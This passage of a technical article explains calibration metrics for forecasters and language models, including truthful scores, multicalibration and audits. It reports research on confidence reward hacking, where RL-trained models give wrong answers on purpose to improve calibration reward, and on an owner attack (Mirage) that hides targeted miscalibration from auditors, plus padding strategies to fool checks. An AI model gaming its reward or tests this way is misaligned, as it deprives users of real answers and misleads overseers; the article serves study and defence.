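A more sophisticated test wouldn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Alvaro Sandroni about any test that passes or fails a forecaster after a finite number of forecasts. If someone who knows the true probabilities passes with high probability, then someone who knows only the test can pass with the same probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

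All of this depends on feedback. Someone who publishes forecasts of real events over many months gets it as those events resolve, but a language model taking a fixed test doesn't.

### A score that doesn't reward pooling

The Brier score favours honest reports, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster of coin flips still averages 0.25. Theorists therefore want a calibration measure to have three properties. It is complete if its expected value shrinks to zero for every calibrated forecaster as the test grows, and sound if it doesn't shrink to zero for a miscalibrated one. It is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest possible expected value. Soundness is needed because a measure that gave everyone zero would be complete and truthful but couldn't detect miscalibration.

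Haghtalab and colleagues were the first to study this combination systematically, and found that no existing measure had all three properties, even approximately. Hartline and colleagues then constructed a measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), that has all three exactly for a test whose answers all come in before anyone sees an outcome. For T answers with confidences r and outcomes y (1 if correct, 0 if not), the calculation is as follows.

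1. Pick a cut-off q at random between 0 and 1, and put the answers with confidence below q in one bin and the rest in the other.
2. In each bin, add up r − y over all the answers.
3. Square the two sums, add the squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

As a formula,

ATB = average over q of [(sum of r − y where r < q)² + (sum of r − y where r ≥ q)²] / T²

A computer doesn't need to try every cut-off, since the result changes only where q passes one of the reported confidences.

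To see why ATB is truthful, take any bin and let p be the true probability for each answer in it. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

expected value of (sum of r − y)² = (sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p)

Honest reports make the term (sum of r − p)² zero, which is its minimum. The noise term, the sum of p(1 − p), doesn't contain r. Added over both bins, it comes to the same total wherever the cut-off falls, so a model can change which answers share a bin by changing its reports, but it can't change the total noise.

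Ordinary calibration errors lack this property because they divide by the size of each bin. If ECE used squared gaps, each bin would contribute

(sum of r − y)² / (T × bin size)

For an honest model, the expected contribution of a bin is then the average of p(1 − p) in that bin, divided by T. A bin with ten answers adds about as much noise as a bin with a thousand, so each additional bin raises the expected error. In the running example, the expected squared error would be 0.00076 for the informed model, which uses four bins, and 0.00019 for the constant model, which uses one.

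Hartline and colleagues compare honest and averaged reports on a test with two questions, whose true chances of a correct answer are 0.25 and 0.75. The honest model reports these numbers, and the averaging model reports 0.5 for both questions. The table gives both models' ATB for each possible result, along with their ECE computed with exact-value bins.

| Result | Chance | ECE, honest | ECE, averaged | ATB, honest | ATB, averaged |
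|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Both right | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.203 | 0.250 |
| Only the 0.75 answer right | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Only the 0.25 answer right | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The honest ATB when both answers are wrong shows how the averaging works. Half of all cut-offs fall outside 0.25 to 0.75 and leave both answers in one bin. The errors there add up to 1, which squared is 1. The other half put the answers in separate bins, which gives 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The average of 1 and 0.625 is 0.8125, and dividing by 2² gives 0.203.

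Averaging halves the expected ECE but leaves the expected ATB unchanged. The averaged reports get a better ATB when exactly one of the two answers is right and a worse one when both are right or both are wrong, and these effects cancel.

An evaluator who prefers ordinary bins can get a truthful score with a smaller change. Hartline and colleagues show that it is enough to square the gaps and put the same number of answers in every bin, breaking ties at random. Dividing by bin size is then harmless because all the sizes are equal. A constant model no longer benefits from having one bin, because the scorer splits its answers into as many bins as any other model's. Roelofs and colleagues had already recommended bins with equal numbers of answers because they gave less biased estimates.

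The proof requires independent outcomes. If a test contains many near-copies of the same question, their outcomes are correlated, and the variance of their sum is no longer just the sum of their variances.

### Truthful scores and uninformative models

A truthful score removes the reward for pooling, but it barely penalises a calibrated model for making less informative predictions. On a test with exactly 250 questions of each kind, all four models in the running example have an expected ATB of 0.00019.

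A small difference appears if the tester instead draws 1,000 questions independently from a large pool with equal shares of the four kinds. For a calibrated model on T questions drawn this way, the expected ATB is the expected Brier score divided by T. To derive this, fix a cut-off q and look at the lower bin. Let d be r − y for an answer that falls in the bin, and 0 for one that doesn't. The model is calibrated, so r − y averages zero at every level of confidence, and d therefore has an expected value of zero. The values of d for different questions are independent, so the cross terms in the square vanish and

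expected value of (sum of d)² = T × expected value of d²

The same holds for the upper bin. Each answer is in exactly one of the two bins, so together they give T times the expected value of (r − y)², which is T times the expected Brier score. Dividing by T² leaves

expected ATB = expected Brier score / T

This holds for every cut-off, so averaging over cut-offs changes nothing.

| Model | Expected Brier score | Expected ATB, T = 1,000 | Expected ATB, T = 100,000 |
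|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.19 | 0.00019 | 0.0000019 |
| Mixing | 0.20 | 0.00020 | 0.0000020 |
| Topic-average | 0.23 | 0.00023 | 0.0000023 |
| Constant | 0.24 | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 |

The informed model is now ahead because the number of easy questions varies between draws. Its confidences change with the questions drawn, while the constant model always reports 0.6.

In practice, this difference is too small to detect. The constant model's ATB is (accuracy − 0.6)², which on 1,000 questions varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about 0.00034, nearly seven times the gap between the two models. A longer test doesn't help, because the gap and the noise both shrink in proportion to 1/T. But the gap in the Brier score stays at 0.05 as the number of questions grows, while the noise around it shrinks.

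No better design can avoid this. The constant model is calibrated, so any complete measure must give it an error that shrinks to zero. ATB is good at the job it was built for. A model that reported 0.7 for every answer with a true accuracy of 0.6 would have an expected ATB of about 0.01, around fifty times that of the informed model. (ATB is in squared units, so 0.01 corresponds to an overall error of 10 points.)

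### Truthful scores for forecasts made in sequence

The strategic forecaster in the three-block example also defeats ATB. The errors of the 112 forecasts of 50% add up to zero and the other forecasts are all correct, so the ATB is zero. An honest forecaster would expect an ATB of about 0.0003. The proof of truthfulness fails here because the forecaster chooses some reports after seeing earlier outcomes, so the contents of the bins depend on those outcomes.

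Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the gain from misreporting by scoring a random half of the record. Each day has a one-half chance of counting, and the score is the total smooth calibration error on the days that count, averaged over all possible selections. The forecaster can't rely on one error to cancel another, because either may be left out. In the three-block example, an honest forecaster would expect a total error of about 2.8 over the 300 days, and the strategic one about 2.1. Misreporting still lowers the error, but by about a quarter instead of to zero. They prove that, in general, an honest forecaster's expected error is never more than a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

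People who act on forecasts may also want a measure that limits the regret of anyone who trusts the forecasts, meaning how much better that person would have done with the best single fixed forecast. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove that a measure with this guarantee can't also be complete and truthful, even approximately. One such existing measure encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects the true probabilities, because nobody can then exploit the exact point at which a decision flips. With this noise, a measure that again scores a random half of the days is approximately truthful.

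This left open whether a complete and sound measure could be exactly truthful for forecasts made in sequence. Gokul and colleagues prove that it can't, even if the outcomes are independent. (Two manuscripts by Dewasurendra reached related results independently, using a stricter definition of truthfulness.)

The argument is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather on each of the first n days, and rain is certain on the next n. With probability 1 in 2ⁿ, the first n days are all dry. An honest forecaster would then have said 50% on n dry days and 100% on n rainy days, which looks badly miscalibrated. A strategic forecaster who keeps saying 50% after a dry start would have 2n forecasts of 50%, with rain on exactly half of the days. If n is large enough, a complete and sound measure must give the strategic forecaster the better score. The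 two forecasters behave identically after every other start, so the strategic one has the better expected score.

For measures that do take order into account, Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of generating a long record. In both, a fair coin decides the weather. The forecast in the calibrated record is always 50%, while in the miscalibrated one it is 50% on dry days and 100% on wet days. A complete and sound measure must eventually give the miscalibrated record a higher expected error. They then switch from the calibrated record to the miscalibrated one a single day at a time, starting with the first day. The expected error must rise at some step, and the only change at that step is that a wet day gets a forecast of 100% instead of 50%. There must therefore be some history after which a forecaster who is certain of rain does better by saying 50%. The last step is to set up true probabilities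 under which that history can occur.

The history may be extremely rare, so the proof guarantees only a tiny gain. For 100 forecasts, the gain is on the order of 10⁻³², too small to motivate any forecaster. Existing measures permit much larger gains, as the three-block example shows, but the proof does not rule out better measures.

Gokul and colleagues construct such a measure in two steps. They take the smooth calibration error, averaged over the T forecasts, subtract an allowance for noise and replace any negative result with zero. An honest forecaster on a long record almost always scores zero on this part, so misreporting can gain almost nothing there. They then add a small multiple of the Brier score, which penalizes misreporting. The allowance and the multiple are both T^(−a), where the designer chooses a between 0 and 1/2. On long enough records, an honest forecaster's expected score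 is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2a)/64) times the best achievable, a factor that approaches 1 very quickly once T is large. The measure is still complete and sound.

With a = 1/4, the three-block example has an allowance of 0.24. After 56 days of rain in the first block, the honest forecaster would score 0.020 and the strategic one 0.022, so the repair no longer helps. But the allowance also masks real errors, since it is still 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts and 0.03 for a million. Someone who was overconfident by 8 points in all of 10,000 forecasts would be penalized only through the Brier term, which counts for a tenth of its usual weight. A larger value of a makes the allowance smaller, but a longer record is then needed to guarantee truthfulness.

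## Evidence from trained language models

The four models in the running example are invented, but the errors of real models also cancel in pooled scores. This can happen by accident when a model's confidence doesn't follow the difficulty of the questions closely enough, and there is good evidence of this in widely used language models. Training can also cause it by rewarding a model for giving answers whose chances of being correct are easy to state, and a model's owner can cause it by deliberately tampering with the model's confidence. The evidence for these last two causes comes from experiments in which researchers created the problem themselves.

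### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. Across all question sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, and they got 79% of answers right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

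These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty. The test gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. The difficulty of each question is therefore known before any model answers, which avoids picking groups by their outcomes.

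On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability only 9.6%. On the easiest, where the guess had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%. The models' confidence was 24.6 points too high on the hardest questions and 11.5 points too low on the easiest. On a test with 2.1 of the easiest questions for each of the hardest, mean confidence and mean accuracy would both be about 66%, and the models would look neither overconfident nor underconfident.

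ECE is harder to game in this case because answers given with 34% and 80% confidence fall into different bins. It misses the errors only when hard and easy questions get similar confidence. The LifeEval results for individual models show how much this matters.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 1.9 points |
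| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 6.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 10.0 points |

GPT-o3 looks almost perfect on average and has a low ECE, but the trend in the last column implies a swing of about 15 points between the hardest and easiest questions. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted its confidence to difficulty at all. This showed up as a high ECE because LifeEval is so hard that even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time. On a test where it was right 80% of the time, Claude Haiku 3 could have had an ECE near zero, like the constant model.

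Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is noise. If confidence is an imprecise signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, even without any incentive. The topic-average model, which ignores difficulty, is an extreme case. Better information reduces the effect. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

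They also left out the plainest hedges, 54 responses in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them.

Errors can cancel only if a model is underconfident on some tasks, and many models aren't. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy for 12 models on standard and hard tasks. All 12 were more overconfident on the hard tasks, but 11 were overconfident on the standard ones too. The exception, a Claude model, was 2.5 points underconfident on standard tasks and 19.6 points overconfident on hard ones, so it would take about eight standard questions to offset each hard one. *BAS* (2026), which scores confidence by the decisions it leads to, also found that even frontier models can be severely overconfident on difficult tasks. Even when a model is overconfident on both easy and hard questions, pooling them makes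 its errors on the hard ones look smaller.

### Rewards that teach a model to give up

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model answer many questions and adjusts it towards the answers that earned the most reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing carries no penalty and stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Developers can also reward confidence that matches accuracy, but Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose, which they call confidence reward hacking.

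In their setup, a model that states confidence c earns f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. One scheme, Brier-2, pays 1 for a correct answer and subtracts twice the Brier penalty:

f(c) = 1 − 2(1 − c)²
g(c) = −2c²

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast, so

expected reward = p − 2[(c − p)² + p(1 − p)]

For any given answer, honesty is still the best policy, because the reward is highest when c = p. An honest model then expects

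c − 2c(1 − c) = 2c² − c

This is negative whenever c is between 0 and 0.5. With a 25% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.125. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 is certain to be wrong, so its confidence is perfectly accurate and its reward is g(0) = 0. Giving up therefore has a higher expected reward than trying whenever c is in this range.

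Log-1 uses a logarithmic penalty instead, and it rewards giving up more than trying when the chance of being correct is below about 0.65. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, with no added reward for correctness, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns as much as one that is certain to be right, and is much easier to produce.

Tan and colleagues tested these incentives on small open models. In one of their datasets, HotpotQA-Modified, each question comes with a set of source passages, two of which are needed for the answer. They kept both for the easy questions, removed one for the medium questions and removed both for the hard ones, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. The table gives results for one of these models, Qwen 2.5 3B, after training with each reward. The last three columns cover all questions.

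| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.551 | 0.549 | −0.13 |
| Brier-1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| Brier-2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.17 |
| Log-1 | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.05 |
| Brier score alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

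(Brier-1 is the same as Brier-2 except that it subtracts the Brier penalty only once.)

With Brier-2, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Tan and colleagues also looked at three hand-picked questions from the last training step, each attempted eight times. The model answered one every time, with a confidence of 60 or 70. On another, it gave up in six of the eight attempts. On the third, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar every time, with a confidence of 0.

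The calibration scores improve as the answers get worse. The Brier score exposed the constant model, but it also favours the models that give up. A model can reduce the q(1 − q) term to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, whereas weather forecasters can't control whether it rains. The models' scores can't be compared directly, because each model's choice of answers determines the cases it is scored on. AUROC has the same problem. It was 0.75 with Brier-1, 0.89 with Brier-2 and 0.97 with Log-1, because an answer of "Unknown" with zero confidence is easy to distinguish from a correct one. Accuracy minus the Brier score does rank Brier-1 first.

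Training Qwen 2.5 3B with Brier-2 raised its accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones, leaving overall accuracy well below the 42% that correctness-only training would have reached. A developer who compared only overall accuracy before and after training could miss this. The model got 28.1% of these questions right before any training and 28.6% after training with Brier-2, while its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.04, which looks like a large gain in calibration with no loss of accuracy.

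It is debatable whether all of this is hacking. When both necessary passages are missing, many users would rather read "Unknown" than a guess that is wrong four times in five. Tan and colleagues count every "Unknown" as a wrong answer and leave open whether a model should be encouraged to say it lacks information. The Log-1 result is harder to defend, because the model failed on 80% of the easy questions, for which it had both passages.

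The incentive also doesn't always have an effect. Brier-2 barely reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the standard version of HotpotQA or on BigMath, a set of maths problems, but it reduced accuracy to nearly zero on the harder maths problems of DeepMath-103K. Log-1 did no visible harm to Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, on HotpotQA-Modified, but Brier-2 did. After training with Brier-2, Gemma declined to answer 67% of the hard questions, compared with 0.3% after correctness-only training, according to a second language model acting as judge. Tan and colleagues don't yet know what determines when the hacking appears.

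### Rewards that resist this

Tan and colleagues prove that a reward scheme gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose if it meets three conditions.

1. For any given answer, the true chance of being right is the best confidence to state. This requires p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 for every p, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.
2. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
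3. At confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0).

These conditions ensure that an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance c of being right rises. The expected reward is c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c), and its slope is [f(c) − g(c)] + [c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c)]. The second bracket is zero by condition 1. By condition 2, f(c) − g(c) is smallest at c = 0, and by condition 3 it isn't negative there, so the slope is never negative.

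Brier-2 fails condition 3 because, at zero confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Under Brier-1 both earn 0, so it passes. An honest model's expected reward under Brier-1 is c², which rises with c. A logarithmic penalty is also safe if its weight is small enough and the model can't state a confidence of exactly 0. Tan and colleagues tried a version with a weight of about 0.19 and found no sign of hacking.

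Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed Brier-1 and proved that it rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. They showed that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if their penalties are bounded, which excludes the plain logarithmic rule. They used Brier-1 to train Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some passages. Compared with correctness-only training, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% to 62.1%). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model hadn't just learned to state its average accuracy every time.

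On six other datasets, the same model had an average ECE of 0.21. That is much better than the 0.46 after correctness-only training, but seven times the 0.03 it had on the kind of question it was trained on. A developer who reported only the 0.03 would mislead users about how far to trust the model on other kinds of question.

A different approach doesn't require a stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, propose a quiz with an announced threshold t. As Tan and colleagues describe it, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering pays only if

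p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 0.75. In general, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t.

The two approaches are closely related. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and the scorer treats it as answering in every quiz whose threshold is below c and abstaining in the rest. Averaging over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on threshold t, gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly Brier-1. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme meeting their conditions is an average of this kind, plus fixed amounts that don't favour wrong answers. Brier-2 also has a threshold in effect, since a model scores better by giving up when its confidence is below 0.5. But a developer who uses Brier-2 may not know about this threshold, whereas the quiz's threshold is announced.

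Errors can still cancel when a model is trained with a sound reward. Tan and colleagues divided the BigMath problems into three groups by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had solved them. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 3B after training with Brier-1.

| Problems | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.953 | 0.861 | 0.092 |
| Medium | 0.748 | 0.716 | 0.051 |
| Hard | 0.312 | 0.505 | 0.193 |
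| All | 0.668 | 0.692 | 0.024 |

The overall ECE is less than half of the lowest ECE of any group. This is the hard-easy effect again, in a model trained specifically to state accurate confidence. The reward can't have encouraged it, because Brier-1 scores each answer separately and any error in confidence lowers the expected reward for that answer.

### Whether models mix their confidence on purpose

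None of these experiments shows a model mixing confident and hedged answers in order to pass a calibration test. Michael and colleagues measured the confidence of deployed models, but didn't test whether it changed when the models had something to gain from a good score. The models that Tan and colleagues trained learned to give worse answers with accurate confidence. That differs from padding, which would have lowered their reward. Padding would increase reward only if a developer rewarded low calibration error over a whole batch of answers, and no one has yet shown that a language model trained that way would learn to pad.

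To show that a deployed model does this strategically, researchers would need evidence that it has better information about its chances of being right than it states, and that this difference depends on whether someone is scoring its calibration. The difference alone would be weak evidence of strategy. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in words with the models' internal confidence signals on 10 tasks. The two agreed only weakly on individual questions. Changing the attitude expressed in the prompt could raise stated confidence without improving the agreement, which suggests that stated confidence simply conveys the model's information poorly. The paper recommends checking whether a model's stated confidences have collapsed to a few values or become inflated.

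Overconfidence is widespread among deployed models and produces a high ECE, which is also some evidence against successful gaming. This argument doesn't apply to models like GPT-o3, which had a low ECE on LifeEval. We can't tell from the published scores whether such models' low ECE is accidental or strategic, although an accident is the simpler explanation.

### Owners who lower confidence deliberately

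A model's owner may have a clearer motive. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender whose model passes uncertain cases on to a slow manual review. The lender could discourage a group of applicants it doesn't want, without rejecting them, by making the model less confident about them. The model's predictions stay the same, so an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong.

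The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage, and tested it on image, tabular and synthetic data, but not on language models. The owner first trains a normal model, then trains it further to spread its probability almost evenly over all possible labels inside the chosen region, with a little extra on the correct one. The model should still predict as usual outside that region. In one experiment, the model sorted pictures into 20 categories, and the attack targeted pictures of willows. It aimed for a probability of about 0.19 on the correct category and 0.04 on each of the others. The correct category still usually had the highest probability, so accuracy on willows stayed at 92%.

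| Data and targeted region | Share of data | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, part of one class | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, willows | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace photos, white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loan repayment, one type of applicant | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
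| Income, married professionals | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

The gap in the targeted bin was 1.9 to 4.1 times the overall ECE. In a reliability diagram, an auditor sees this gap as a point well above the diagonal at the confidence level the owner targeted. For the loan data, the overall ECE of 0.029 would pass as good calibration in most papers.

Overall ECE may detect this manipulation even less reliably than these figures indicate. If willows make up 1% of the test pictures, changing the model's confidence on them can't move the ECE by more than 0.02, yet it rose by 0.12. The extra training must have changed the model's confidence on other pictures as well. A more careful owner could avoid this, since Rabanser and colleagues prove that one can add neurons to a network that change its output only inside a chosen region. The ECE would then hardly move, even though the model's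 confidence on willows would be just as badly affected.

The proposed audit therefore checks each bin separately and fails the model if any gap exceeds a fixed tolerance. The model's owner proves the result with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor can be sure that the confidences came from the model under test, but learns nothing about its internal workings. The proof took less than a second per case for the tabular models and more than five minutes per photo for UTKFace.

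A failed audit doesn't prove tampering, since models can be miscalibrated for innocent reasons. A pass is less reliable if the auditor's data contain few of the targeted cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that the attack became harder to detect as they removed more of these cases from the data. The auditor should therefore choose the data, because the model's owner could leave those cases out.

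Padding could defeat the bin check too. The model gives each willow picture a confidence of about 0.19 but is right on 92% of them, so its confidence is 0.73 too low. On a picture it is certain to get wrong, the same confidence is 0.19 too high. An owner who could identify such pictures in advance would need to add about four per willow to make the bin's average confidence match its accuracy. An auditor could then find the problem only by checking the willows separately.

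## Checking calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, as well as overall. It extends the separate check that would have exposed the padded willow pictures to every group on the list.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to make predictions about people fairer. Its example is a lender predicting who will repay a mortgage. People in one community are less likely to repay on average, so the lender's algorithm concentrates on other applicants and gives everyone in that community the same low probability. If this number is the community's true average, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for its members, but the creditworthy ones still can't get a loan. Multicalibration protects them if they can be identified from information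 the lender already has and the list of groups includes them as a group.

Groups may overlap, since a question can be hard, in Spanish and about medicine. A developer can recalibrate the model on each group separately only if the groups don't overlap, because otherwise a correction for Spanish questions also changes the model's confidence on medical questions in Spanish.

### The multicalibration error

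To score one group, an evaluator sorts its answers into bins and calculates

group error = sum over bins of |sum of (confidence − outcome) for the group's answers in the bin| / N

where N is the number of answers in the whole test. This equals the ECE within the group multiplied by the group's share of the test. The multicalibration error is the largest of these:

multicalibration error = maximum over groups of (share of answers × ECE within the group)

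In the running example, with trivia and medicine as the groups, the expected gaps are as follows.

| Model | Group | Confidence | Expected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Trivia | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Constant | Medicine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mixing | Trivia | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mixing | Trivia | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mixing | Medicine | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Mixing | Medicine | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
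| Topic-average | Trivia | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Topic-average | Medicine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The informed model has no gaps either. Each topic makes up half of the test, so the constant and mixing models both have a multicalibration error of 0.05, and the other two have an error of zero.

Researchers weight groups in different ways, and the choice matters a great deal for small groups. Suppose a model is overconfident by 50 points on a group that makes up 1% of the test. Weighting by the group's share gives 0.005, which looks negligible. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest ECE of any group without weights, which would be 0.5. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses weights roughly proportional to the square root of a group's share, which gives 0.05. Developers who claim a low multicalibration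 error should therefore say how they weighted the groups.

### Correcting the gaps

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that corrects a model's confidence without retraining the model. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works as follows.

1. For every combination of group and bin (a "cell"), calculate the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.
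2. Pick the cell with the largest value of (share of all answers) × gap².
3. Shift the confidence of the answers in that cell by the gap, so that it matches their accuracy, and round to the nearest value on a fixed grid.
4. Sort the answers into bins again, and repeat until no group has an error above a chosen tolerance.

The developer then applies the same sequence of shifts to the confidence of each new answer.

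When the groups are topics, the algorithm turns the mixing model into the informed model in four shifts. It raises easy trivia from 0.8 to 0.9 and hard trivia from 0.4 to 0.5, and lowers easy medicine from 0.8 to 0.7 and hard medicine from 0.4 to 0.3. It shifts the constant model only twice, up to 0.7 for trivia and down to 0.5 for medicine. The constant model is then identical to the topic-average model, and the algorithm stops because no gaps remain.

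Apart from small rounding effects, each shift lowers the Brier score by the cell's share of answers times the squared gap. This follows from the formula for the expected penalty. Each of the mixing model's four shifts changes a quarter of the answers by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.0025. Together they lower it from 0.20 to 0.19, the informed model's score. The constant model's two shifts lower its score from 0.24 to 0.23. The algorithm must eventually stop, because every shift lowers the Brier score by at least a minimum amount and the score can't fall below zero.

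Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that multicalibration, unlike many other fairness requirements, barely reduces accuracy. That holds when the developer has enough data to estimate the gaps well. With small cells, the algorithm may correct gaps that are only noise.

### What the list leaves out

Checking by topic catches errors that cancel between topics, but a model can pass without distinguishing between questions in the same topic. The topic-average model passes even though it is wrong by 0.2 on every question, twice the error of the mixing model, which fails. Ranking the four models by multicalibration error would tie the topic-average model with the informed one and put it ahead of the mixing model, which has a better Brier score.

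Adding easy and hard questions as groups exposes this model's miscalibration. Among easy questions, its trivia answers all have a confidence of 0.7 but are right 90% of the time, and its medicine answers all have a confidence of 0.5 but are right 70% of the time. The gap is 0.2 for both topics, and it is the same size for both among hard questions. With all four groups on the list, the correction algorithm turns even the constant model into the informed one. It corrects for difficulty first, because those gaps are larger, which produces the mixing model, and then corrects for topic. If the list included only the difficulty groups, the mixing model would pass.

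A model can also pad its answers within a listed group. For example, if 90% of the medical answers in the 90% confidence bin are right, the bin would pass a check for medicine even if all the wrong answers were about one drug.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of errors cancelling within a topic. They estimated the probability that each answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was correct, and used multicalibration to correct these estimates by topic. Among computer-security answers with an estimate of 70–80%, the mean estimate was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the estimates looked very well calibrated. They then separated out the answers where the model's written reasoning included several plausible options.

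| Computer-security answers in the 70–80% bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning considered several answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All others | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Together | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The figures imply that about 39% of the answers were in the overconfident group. Nothing suggests that this mix was deliberate. The correction by topic was not designed to separate the two kinds of answer.

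The evaluator can't just keep adding groups. If every possible question had its own group, only the true probabilities would pass, but no test has enough answers to check that many groups. Hansen and colleagues also note that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect model fails, for instance by collecting all the answers it got wrong. Failure on that group doesn't measure the quality of the model's confidence, for the reason Dawid gave when he excluded subsets picked after seeing the outcomes.

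Hébert-Johnson and colleagues likewise count only groups that someone could identify from the data available when making the prediction. The computer-security case meets this condition because anyone who can read the model's reasoning can sort the answers into groups before knowing which are right.

### How many answers the check needs

The gaps in the running example are easy to detect on a test of 1,000 questions. The constant and mixing models both have an average confidence of 0.6 on the 500 medicine questions and an expected accuracy of 0.5. The standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.1 is about five standard errors.

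More groups and bins make the check much more expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a gap of 0.1 in a single cell, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gap. The number of answers needed in that cell is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 196

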